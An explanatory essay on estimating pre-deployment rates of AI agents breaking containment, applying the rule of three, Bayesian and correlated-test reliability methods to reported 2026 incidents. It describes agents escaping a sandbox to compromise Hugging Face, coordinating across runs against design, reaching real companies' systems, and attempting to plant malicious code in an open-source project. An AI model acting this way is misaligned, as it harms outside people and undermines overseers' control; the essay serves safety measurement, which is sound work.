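# Estimating how often long-running AI agents will break containment, before they are deployed

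## The event, the unit of exposure and the rate

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, running code, reading files and calling other software with little human direction. Developers test agents before release, usually in a closed environment to contain any failures. This testing finds common failures but reveals much less about a failure that happens once in many thousands of runs, which will still happen many times once agents run millions of times.

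Suppose a developer has run an agent a thousand times and it has never got out of its environment. Customers will run it several million times. The clean record rules out a failure rate of one in a hundred, but it fits a rate of one in ten thousand almost as well as it fits zero, and one in ten thousand means hundreds of failures over several million runs. Waiting for a failure is slow, because an event with probability p appears about once in 1/p ordinary runs (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*). *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) adds that a developer can watch a system in use for an arbitrarily long time and still not see every way in which it fails. Most methods for estimating rare events do not address this second problem and require an exact definition of failure beforehand.

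### What counts as a failure

A *boundary violation* is an action by an agent outside the limits set for it, whether technical (the network is cut off) or stated in instructions (leave the production database alone). A *containment failure* is a boundary violation that affects systems or people outside the environment meant to hold the agent. If an agent on a fully sealed machine reads an answer key that its instructions put off limits, it has committed a boundary violation but not a containment failure.

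The environment is usually a sandbox. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) defines one as a controlled and instrumented environment for testing AI systems under bounded risk, with explicit means to isolate and monitor them, intervene, and capture evidence. The sandbox's boundary includes rules about data, operations and governance as well as the technical barrier. Three incidents from 2026 show where the definitions need care.

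According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped a sandbox that its builders believed was secure. They got past the controls that kept them off the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. This was a boundary violation and a containment failure under any definition. Agents in separate runs had also been passing messages to one another, which the design of those runs did not allow. Those messages were boundary violations, but they were containment failures only if the environment is defined as each sandbox rather than the company's whole research network. The developer has to choose that definition before counting anything.

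An agent can also cross a boundary that somebody left open by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes runs in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The prompts stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the access on. The models broke no barrier to get online, and the prompts did not limit where they could look. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) treats the relevant question in such cases as whether the objective and the environment specify what must remain off limits. Here the environment should have done so but did not. It is sensible to count violations against the limits the developer intended and wrote down before the run, even if the configuration did not enforce them. Otherwise a worse sandbox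 would yield fewer violations. Under this rule, the case is both a boundary violation and a containment failure. The classification does not depend on intent, so it applies even if a model sincerely believed that a real company was part of the simulation.

The hardest case to classify comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI gave agents internet access so that they could download tools for a cybersecurity exercise, so going online was not a violation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some agents then used that access against real people and organisations, in one case by trying to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project. AISI says that no agent escaped its sandbox, and that it had given no specific instruction against using the access in this way. The actions against outsiders were violations if the scope of the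 task counts as a limit stated in the instructions, and AISI counted them as such when it listed actions "beyond the scope of the testing parameters". Someone who counts only breaches of explicit prohibitions would record no violations. The wider definition suits risk estimation better, because no list of prohibitions covers everything an agent might try, but it requires a person or a grading model to judge scope, and two judges may disagree.

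The actions that reached outside people or systems were also containment failures, even though the sandbox held. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but the definition requires only an effect. In products, too, the state of the sandbox is a poor guide to whether containment failed. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a disclosed flaw in which the sandbox worked as designed but a user's data still got out.

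### An open boundary and an agent that crosses it

Call a boundary *open* if there is some route out that this agent, with its tools and its time, could take. Then, for a single run,

P(containment failure) = P(boundary is open) × P(agent crosses, given that it is open).

The equation is exact because, by this definition, nothing crosses a closed boundary. Whether a boundary is open depends partly on the agent's ability, since a stronger model may be able to get through a flaw that nobody has found and that a weak model can't use. OpenAI's sandbox was open in this sense. Where a tester grants internet access on purpose, the first factor is one, so the result equals the second factor.

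The first factor depends mostly on the environment. Irregular, the outside firm that ran the misconfigured evaluations for Anthropic, also tested models for OpenAI, which reported that a misconfiguration in those tests let its models reach the public internet as well. Direct inspection is a more efficient way to find such a gap than running an agent on ordinary tasks, since most of those runs may never go near it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators review what agents have permission to reach, instruct capable models to attempt escapes from production sandboxes, and attack the isolation controls.

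The tester estimates the second factor by deliberately opening the boundary in a replica where nothing real is at stake and counting how often the agent crosses it. Anthropic did roughly this in a later assessment of its incidents. In a misconfigured exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, Claude Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. These figures are not crossing rates for everyday work, because the task left no legitimate way to succeed. Anthropic is also cautious about applying the results to the real world, because the replica really was a simulation.

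Suppose those were the crossing rates anyway, and that the boundary is open in one run in a thousand. The failure rate would then be 1 in 1,250 runs for the older model and about 1 in 3,300 for the newer ones. A thousand ordinary runs would include about one with an open boundary, far too few to tell the models apart, whereas a hundred runs in the replica would easily be enough.

Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and also that Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail. A low value for one factor is therefore no reason to skip measuring the other. Nuclear regulators split their problem in a similar way. In a study of five American power plants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated how often accidents would damage the reactor core and separately assessed how the containment structures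 would perform in those accidents.

### Runs, exposure and hazard

A *run* is one agent working on one task from start to stop. The seven runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and one comprised 1,881 actions. *Exposure* is the amount of opportunity to fail, measured in runs, actions or agent-hours. A failure rate can't be interpreted without its unit of exposure. In a single evaluation, for example, AISI catalogued 19 actions across 10 of 122 runs, so the count is 19 by action but 10 by run. The unit can also be larger than a run. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes that test records concern single attempts, whereas a statement about deployment risk concerns a *campaign*, which is many attempts by an agent at the same goal within a stated budget.

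For most purposes the run is the natural unit. Yang and colleagues define the event on the model's whole output. A function equals 1 if the output has the property of interest and 0 if not, and the failure probability is the average of that function over everything the model might produce. Under this definition, an agent that breaks containment at action 40 and again at action 4,000 has produced one failed run.

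*Hazard* is the chance of failure in the next moment of a run, given none so far. If the hazard at action t is h(t), the probability of getting through T actions without a failure is the product

(1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T)).

If the hazard h is constant, the chance of getting through T units of exposure without an event is (1 − h)^T. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) measured exposure in the minutes a human would need for a task, and found that a constant hazard explained agents' success on research and engineering tasks about as well as a more complex curve. With a constant hazard, an agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the agent's chance of success.

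A constant error rate is convenient but probably wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit, though harder tasks may explain part of the gap. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), one model completed 75.8% of short tasks. If its errors were independent, it would have completed 33.0% of tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22.2%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats independent compounding of errors as a null model that nobody has confirmed as a law.

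Researchers disagree even about whether the hazard rises or falls during a task. Ord later concluded that it falls, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the usual success curves cannot determine the direction. Agents tend to fail hard tasks early, so the tasks that remain are easier, and a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard looks like a single falling hazard. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish such a mixture from a hazard that falls within each task, if the runs are independent given the task. Zhao's results for five frontier models, based on an earlier release of data from the evaluator METR, are evidence against a falling or constant hazard, but they rely on several assumptions that the data cannot test. With the later release, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human completion times.

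All of this concerns failing at a task, which is different from leaving an environment. The little direct evidence on boundaries also suggests that the hazard depends on what happened earlier in the run. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident from points near harmful actions and inserted a reminder of the task's scope, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% if three of its own turns followed the reminder. A developer who measures a rate in short runs and multiplies it to estimate the risk in long ones may therefore get the wrong estimate.

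### From one action to a fleet

If each of n trials fails with probability p, independently of the others, all of them succeed with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the failure probability p is one in a million per action and a run has n = 5,000 actions, the probability that the run contains at least one failure is 1 − (0.999999)^5,000, or 0.499%, about one run in 200. This is close to n times p, which is a good approximation when n times p is small. In a fleet of 100,000 runs, at least one failure is almost certain (the probability of none is less than 10^−200), so the expected number of failed runs, 499, is a more useful measure.

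The next table repeats the sum for smaller rates, and adds the probability that a test of 1,000 runs would have come out clean.

| Failure rate per action | Rate per run of 5,000 actions | Chance of no failure in 1,000 test runs | Expected failed runs in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 200 | 0.7% | 499 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2,000 | 61% | 50 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 20,000 | 95% | 5 |
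| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 200,000 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

If the failure rate is one in ten million actions, the developer will more likely than not see no failures in testing, and then about fifty across the deployed fleet. To keep the chance of any failure across the fleet to 1%, the rate would have to be about one in ten million *runs*, or two in a hundred billion actions.

Published figures allow a rough check of the formula. On a benchmark of prompt injection, the planting of hostile instructions in what an agent reads, Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeed roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The formula turns 0.1% into 9.5%, which is more precise than an input with one significant figure can justify. Rounding could explain the difference between 9.5% and the reported 5–6%, since a true single-attempt rate of 0.06%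 gives just under 6%. Variation between targets could also explain it, because making 100 attempts instead of one adds little to the success rate against a well-defended target.

### The statistical terms

A *probability distribution* lists the possible outcomes of a trial and the probability of each. For example, a run either fails, with probability p, or does not, with probability 1 − p. Trials are *independent and identically distributed* if they all follow the same distribution and the outcome of one does not change the probabilities for another. The conversion above assumes that runs meet this condition, but agents that pass messages between runs, as OpenAI's did, violate it.

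A shared environment also makes runs dependent on one another, in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose the boundary has a 1 in 100 chance of being open, and the agent crosses an open boundary in half of its runs. The rate per run is then 1 in 200, as in the first row of the table. If chance opens or closes the boundary separately for each run, 100,000 runs produce about 500 failures. If the whole fleet shares one configuration, there is a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of about 50,000. The average is 500 in both cases. But a test of 1,000 runs on that shared configuration would usually find no failures, while 1,000 independent runs would all be clean less than 1% of the time.

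An *estimator* is a rule for guessing an unknown quantity from data. The simplest one here is the number of failed runs divided by the total number of runs. It is used with *naive sampling*, which means running the agent as it would be deployed and counting failures. Evaluators have to specify which quantity they are estimating. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions, and the two can differ meaningfully. Similarly, an agent's failure rate on a thousand chosen tasks can differ from its failure rate on whatever customers will ask for.

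*Variance* measures how widely an estimator's results would scatter over many repeats of the whole test, as the average squared distance from their mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the rate. For rare events, the useful measure is the *relative error*, which is the standard deviation divided by the true rate. An error of one in a thousand is only 1% of a true rate of one in ten, but it is a thousand times a true rate of one in a million. Under naive sampling with independent runs, the relative error is close to one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures, so a relative error of 10% requires about a hundred expected failures. At a rate of 1 in 20,000, that takes two million runs, or twenty million agent-hours if each run lasts ten hours.

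A *confidence bound* gives a limit on the rate instead of a single estimate. A 95% upper bound comes from a method that, over many repetitions of the test, gives a number at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. Any one bound may still be too low, because the guarantee applies to the method and not to each result.

All these calculations treat p as a fixed number. They therefore assume *stationarity*, which means that the probability distribution of outcomes does not change over time, so the thousandth run has the same p as the first. Radioactive decay fits this assumption very well, but an agent may not if it keeps notes between runs, receives a model update or behaves differently when tested.

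## What a test with no failures shows

If each run fails independently with the same probability p, the probability that n runs all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. This shrinks as p grows, so a clean record makes large values of p less plausible. The *zero-failure bound* is the largest value of p that remains plausible after a clean record, at a stated confidence level.

### The rule of three

For 95% confidence, find the p at which a clean record has a probability of exactly 5%:

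(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which leaves

p ≈ 2.996/n ≈ 3/n.

If none of *n* independent runs fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*. After 1,000 clean runs, the rule gives 0.3%, and the exact bound is 0.299%. If the true failure rate were higher, more than 95% of such tests would include at least one failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

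In 1934, Clopper and Pearson published the general method for exact bounds on a proportion. Their usual 95% interval leaves 2.5% beyond each end, so after zero failures in n trials its upper end is about 3.7/n. The rule of three puts the whole 5% on one side, which gives about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand introduced the rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero.

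*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits one of the 1983 examples. A dye that radiologists have used for years causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new dye has caused none in its first 167 patients. The bound is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old dye. Showing that the new dye is no worse would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction. A developer who wants to show that a new agent is no worse than its predecessor has the same problem, usually at much lower rates.

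Bounding the failure rate at one in a million runs takes about 3.0 million runs without a failure. At 20 hours each, those runs total 60 million agent-hours. A developer running 10,000 agents around the clock would need 250 days to finish them, and would probably have replaced the model by then.

The agent's true failure rate also has to be far below the bound for it to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate is exactly one in a million, three million runs will produce no failures only 5% of the time. For a 95% chance of no failures, the true rate would have to be about one in 58 million. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need about 4.7 million runs in total to support the original claim.

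### Measuring the rate instead of bounding it

A bound is the cheap option. Suppose the developer wants to know the rate itself, to within 10% or so. The number of failures in n independent runs has variance np(1 − p), so the observed failure rate has variance p(1 − p)/n. The relative error is the square root of this divided by p:

√(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

A relative error of 10% therefore takes about a hundred expected failures. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that for a language model that fails once in 100,000 queries, a standard error of one in a million requires ten million queries. For an agent that fails once in a million runs, the same relative precision takes 100 million runs, 33 times as many as the bound requires. At 20 hours per run, that is two billion agent-hours.

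The formula doesn't work after a test with no failures. Since p is unknown, the usual estimate is the observed rate, which is zero, and putting that into p(1 − p)/n gives a standard error of zero, as if the test had measured the rate perfectly.

### Whether the next runs will be clean

A Bayesian analysis treats p itself as uncertain. The assessor starts with a *prior*, a distribution that states how probable each value of p is before the test, and updates it on the results to get a *posterior*. The simplest prior is uniform, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Averaged over that prior, the probability of n clean runs is the integral of (1 − p)^n from 0 to 1, which is 1/(n + 1). The probability of n + m clean runs is 1/(n + m + 1) by the same sum. Dividing the second by the first gives

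P(next m runs clean, given n clean) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

If m equals n, this probability is barely more than one half. A developer who has seen 1,000 runs without a failure therefore has about an even chance of seeing another 1,000, and about a 0.1% chance of seeing another million.

The 95% upper bound under the uniform prior is close to 3/(n + 1), almost the same as the rule of three. This agreement is a little misleading, because the uniform prior puts half its weight on failure rates above 50%, which nobody believes of a serious product, and other supposedly neutral priors give different answers. With the Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative that puts more weight near 0 and 1, the bound falls to about 1.9/n and the chance that the next n runs have no failures rises from 50% to 71%. Winkler and colleagues show that within one family of such priors the bound for the new dye can range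 from almost zero to 1.8%. The choice among these priors can decide the result when a test has produced no failures, though it hardly matters when there are plenty.

They prefer a prior that can be justified. If the new dye's expected risk equals the old dye's, and there is a 95% chance that the new dye's risk is less than five times the old dye's, the upper bound after 167 patients is 0.11% instead of 1.8%. Both calculations use the same patient data, so the difference comes entirely from the assessor's prior beliefs about dyes.

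### Littlewood and Strigini's argument

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show before use that software met the most demanding safety targets. Their main example was the requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. In their time-based version of the even-chance result, software that has run for t₀ hours without a failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of surviving another t hours, given no helpful prior belief. An even chance of a billion more failure-free hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of observation first, or about 114,000 years.

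Could a reasonable prior close the gap? They describe prior belief by two numbers, a and b, so that the chance of surviving a further t hours is

((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a.

They then ask what an assessor must have believed before a clean test of 1,000 hours to conclude afterwards that the software has an even chance of lasting a million. One answer is a = 0.11 and b = 837. Setting t₀ = 0 in the formula gives the assessor's belief before the test, a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours, which the test raised to 50%. With larger values of a, the test contributes even less.

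Evidence from elsewhere could in principle supply the strong prior, but Littlewood and Strigini found each kind weak. If a development team has met its target on all of its last ten products, and nothing else is known, the chance that it misses the target on the next is still 1 in 12, even assuming that the new product resembles the old ones. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and the real surroundings may differ. Engineers can build a bridge to withstand more load than it will ever carry, but software often has no comparable load to design for, because particular combinations of events trigger its failures. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. Littlewood and Strigini did not expect better statistics to make up for the missing evidence.

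Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that the limit on how low a failure probability can be validated depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for tests. Later writers had often taken their earlier paper to set a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Cheap computing had already moved the limit by making very long simulated tests possible. They thought that doubts about the tests themselves then mattered more, such as whether the software that judges each result is right. They also defended putting probabilities on design faults. They argued that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone states it, and that probability is the natural way to argue about it. Some practitioners they respected opposed the practice as a temptation to self-delusion.

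Most of this is harder with AI agents. Developers cannot predict an agent's behaviour from a specification, and each new model differs from the last in ways nobody can fully list, so a good record for the old model is only weak evidence about the new one.

### What prior evidence can add

*Conservative Bayesian inference* is the main attempt to use prior evidence without assuming more than it supports. An assessor can rarely justify a complete prior, but may be able to justify one or two statements, such as being 90% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and the assessor reports the least favourable conclusion that any of them gives.

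A small case shows how this works. Suppose the evidence supports a probability c that the agent cannot fail at all (p = 0), and nothing else. The remaining 1 − c could sit on any failure rate. Put it all on one rate, and write y for the probability that this rate produces n clean runs. After n clean runs, the chance of n more is

(c + (1 − c)y²) / (c + (1 − c)y).

Minimising this over y gives 2√c/(1 + √c). If c is 50%, the chance that the next n runs are clean is at least 83%, compared with 50% under the uniform prior. The minimum is 97% if c is 90%, and 48% if c is 10%.

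The guarantee is much weaker over a longer future. With c at 50%, a developer who has seen 1,000 clean runs and plans a million more can count on only a 50.2% chance that all of them will be clean. The prior accounts for 50 percentage points of that, and the 1,000 runs add 0.2. A single failure also invalidates the argument. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) explains that a failure rules out p = 0 and that, if the developer has stated no other prior belief, the worst case is software that almost always fails.

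Caution of this kind requires much more testing if the prior evidence is weak. Salako and Muhammad consider the claim that software has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 *demands* (occasions on which it must act). Under a uniform prior, it takes 4,602 demands without a failure to support this claim. If the assessor keeps only a few of the uniform prior's probabilities and assumes the worst about the rest, it takes between 39,000 and 47,000. They also discuss what to do after a failure. Earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showed that keeping the failure in the record and assuming the fix changed nothing is more cautious than fixing the fault and restarting the count. This raises the number of demands needed to 9,229, even under the uniform prior.

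*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports that limited prior knowledge can support useful conservative claims about self-driving cars. But the prior belief has to be very strong. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) bases this belief on safety subsystems separate from the machine-learning system, which engineers can verify by conventional methods and which can prevent accidents on their own.

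The sandbox is the obvious counterpart for an agent. Careful verification of a small isolation layer might justify high confidence that the boundary is closed, but nobody has comparable grounds for believing that a language model will never try to cross an open boundary. Confidence in the sandbox needs better support than its builders' opinion, since OpenAI's builders also believed their sandbox was secure.

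Beyond some point, more testing stops making up for a weak prior. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving car that moves to new operating conditions. The prior confidence that the car meets its target was 80%. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions, conservative confidence was 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raised it to 89.9%, where it levelled off. This limit depends on the prior assumptions.

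### Runs that share an environment

Suppose a developer spreads 1,000 runs over 20 environments, 50 in each, and all are clean. If runs are independent, the bound is 0.3%. Now suppose that the environment decides the outcome. In some environments the boundary is open and the agent always crosses it, and in the others it never does. The first run in each environment then settles the result for the other 49, so the developer has 20 trials, and the bound is

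1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%.

This is 46 times the original figure, from the same 1,000 runs. It also assumes that the 20 environments are a random sample of those the agent will meet in deployment.

Most cases lie between these extremes, and survey statisticians use an approximation for them. If each group contains m runs, and ρ is the correlation between two runs in the same group, then n runs carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones.

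| Correlation between runs in one environment | Equivalent independent runs | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 671 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 169 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 39 | 7.4% |
| 1 | 20 | 13.9% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the bound six times worse. A clean record can't show which row applies, because a thousand runs without a failure look the same whatever the correlation is. The developer has to estimate the correlation from other tests in which failures did occur, or avoid the problem by using more environments with fewer runs in each.

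A language model's failures are likely to cluster. Kim and colleagues generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. On one problem, about 82% of the model gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions in which one particular fraction was 2/7. A tester who left that value out would have missed most of the failures, however many times they ran the other versions. Arithmetic is very different from breaking containment, but failures would cluster in the same way for an agent that crosses boundaries only under an unusual combination of task and tools.

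Correlation between runs can also mean that more clean runs don't justify more confidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two parameters, the failure probability x and the probability λ that the run after a failure also fails. If λ equals 1, every run repeats the first result, so the probability that all runs are clean is 1 − x, however many there are. A system that fails slightly more often than once in 10,000 runs would then have a probability of almost 0.9999 of passing any number of them.

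They next consider an assessor who mostly believes in independence but gives a 5% chance to positive correlation. As clean results accumulate, the assessor's conservative confidence in a bound of 1 in 10,000 rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. Independent tests of a system with any positive failure rate must eventually produce a failure, so a long enough clean record begins to look like evidence that the tests merely repeat one another. The effect depends on a prior that gives no probability to p = 0, and Salako and Zhao's preliminary results suggest that it is much weaker if perfection is a real possibility. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that some failures in the record can allow confidence in a bound to grow to certainty, presumably because they show that the tests can come out differently.

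### Failures that nobody found

Salako and Zhao mention another reason why tests might all come out clean: whatever judges the results may be wrong. A tester counts detected failures, and the bound on p has to allow for the others. Let s be the detector's *sensitivity*, the probability that it flags a run that did fail. Each run then produces a detected failure with probability s × p. The chance of no detections in n runs is (1 − sp)^n, and the bound becomes

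p ≈ 3/(s × n).

If the detector catches 60% of failures, 1,000 runs without an alert give a bound of 0.5% instead of 0.3%.

The tester must also measure the detector's sensitivity, for instance by planting known violations in the records. If the detector catches all 20 planted violations, the rule for clean records can be applied to its misses, which shows with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is at least 86.1%. Dividing 0.3% by 0.861 raises the bound on the violation rate to about 0.35%. But either the 0.3% bound or the sensitivity bound could be wrong, so the combined confidence is only 90%. Using 97.5% confidence for each restores 95% overall and gives a bound of 0.44%.

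This correction is modest only if the planted violations resemble the real ones. If a monitor doesn't cover one kind of action, its sensitivity to violations of that kind is zero, and more runs won't reveal them. In 2026 developers learned of real incidents that their checks had missed.

Test results are also harder to interpret when the detector can intervene. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that can override a self-driving car. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the outcome does not show whether braking was necessary, and someone has to work out what the car would have done otherwise. A tester who stops an agent's run at a suspicious action must likewise decide whether to count it as a failure. Salako and Muhammad also found that records that combine missed dangers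 with false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even if the assessor tries to use them cautiously. Records of agent tests should therefore list missed violations, false alarms and interrupted runs separately.

A monitor's false-positive rate matters most when the monitor raises its first alert after a long silence. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who tested positive for a metabolic disorder that affects one child in 250,000. She was the first to test positive, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the test's false-positive rate was the rule-of-three bound of 3/13,000, the chance that she had the disorder was about 2%. With their best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, it was about 5%. The bound is a cautious estimate of the test's error rate, but using it is not the cautious choice for the child, because overstating the false-positive rate makes a real case easier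 to dismiss. The same applies to a containment monitor's first alert after thousands of quiet runs.

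## What the containment failures of 2026 show about counting

After containment failures in 2026, the organisations responsible published how many they had found and how many runs they had searched. In July, after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents involving six runs. The failure rate is either 3 or 6 divided by 141,006, depending on whether each incident or each run counts as one failure.

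### Incidents and runs

A *Poisson distribution* gives the probability of each possible count of rare events, if the events are independent and their average rate is constant. If the expected count is μ, the probability of exactly k events is

e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

After three events, the usual 95% interval for μ runs from 0.62, the value at which three or more events have a 2.5% chance, to 8.77, the value at which three or fewer have a 2.5% chance. After six events, the interval runs from 2.20 to 13.06. Dividing these limits by 141,006 gives the corresponding limits for the rate.

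| Unit | Count | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 3 | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,100 |
| Run | 6 | 1 in 23,500 | 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 10,800 |

The interval for the rate per run spans a factor of 6 instead of 14, but most of that extra precision comes from wrongly treating the six failed runs as independent. Four of them came from one model, Claude Opus 4.7, working on one evaluation whose fictional company shared its name with a real one, and all four targeted the real company. If incidents arrive independently and each brings its own number of failed runs, the variance of the total is roughly the sum of the squares of those numbers, which is 4² + 1² + 1² = 18. The Poisson formula gives 6, so the standard error of the rate per run is about 1.7 times what that formula implies.

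The incidents were also not independent, because they all happened in one outside partner's misconfigured environments. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the pattern as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than independent model failures. If we count by cause, there may have been only one event, and the 95% interval for the expected count then runs from 0.025 to 5.57, a factor of 220. We would also have to measure exposure in partners or environments, since 141,006 runs provide little evidence about how often a partner misconfigures a network.

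OpenAI's incident is a more extreme case. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the evaluator METR spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. This could be counted as one incident or as 700 failures. The participation rate is 58%, with a margin of error of three percentage points if each agent decided independently. But the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and nobody knows how many separate decisions there were.

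### The choice of denominator

The July count was also incomplete. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found that its search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, a single run from January 2026 by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brought the total to seven failed runs.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

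| Denominator | Size | Failed runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation runs in the July review | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Transcripts escalated for review | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| All transcripts scanned | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

The number of failed runs rose by one and the rate fell by a factor of about 2,900, although the agents had not changed. The wider set included training environments, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and logs from subagents (helpers that a main agent starts). One run can leave several transcripts, so the units also differ. A wide search is a sensible way to look for incidents, but its size is a poor measure of exposure because it includes a very large number of runs that probably had no way out.

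For cybersecurity evaluations with possible internet access, the July denominator is much closer to the right one, but it leaves out the missed transcripts. Adding them to the denominator, and the failure they contained to the numerator, gives a rate of about 1 in 20,000 if few transcripts were missed and a lower rate if many were.

Counting runs can also hide differences in their length. All seven failed runs lasted about ten hours or more, and some of the failures came late. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it turned to the real company. A tester who stopped every run at 1,500 actions would have recorded that run as clean. If only 1% of the 141,006 runs were long enough for such a failure, the six failures would have come from 1,410 runs, a rate of 1 in 235.

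The Mythos 5 run shows that the failure time used to estimate a hazard depends on which event counts as failure. The model reached the internet at about action 30 but did not publish the package that affected outside systems until about action 1,400.

A rate can also look reassuring because its unit is very small. Anthropic reports that one group of unwanted actions, aimed at completing the user's task rather than any independent goal, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may produce thousands in a run. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and completions were independent, 17% of runs with 1,881 completions would contain at least one such action.

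### Rates with an open boundary

Anthropic reported far higher rates in its replica of the misconfigured exercise, with 82% for Claude Mythos 5, 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1 from 150 runs. If each model had 150 runs, the margin of error is about six points for Mythos 5 and seven or eight for the others, so the rates for the two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, are statistically indistinguishable.

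The rate for Mythos 5 is about 19,000 times the July rate of 1 in 23,500. Under the two-factor formula, this could be because the boundary was rarely open in the July runs. If every model crossed an open boundary 82% of the time, the boundary must have been open in about 1 in 19,000 of those runs. But Anthropic had selected those runs because Claude could have obtained internet access in them, so a route out may have existed in many more.

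A better explanation is that most agents with a way out had no reason to use it. In three of the four incidents, the agent had trouble with its intended target before it turned elsewhere. The early Opus 4.6 model had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abort the task, failed because of another misconfiguration, and tried to give up seven more times. Call an agent *stuck* if it can't finish its task within the limits. Every agent in the replica was stuck. The crossing probability then has two parts:

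P(cross | open) = P(stuck | open) × P(cross | open and stuck) + P(not stuck | open) × P(cross | open and not stuck).

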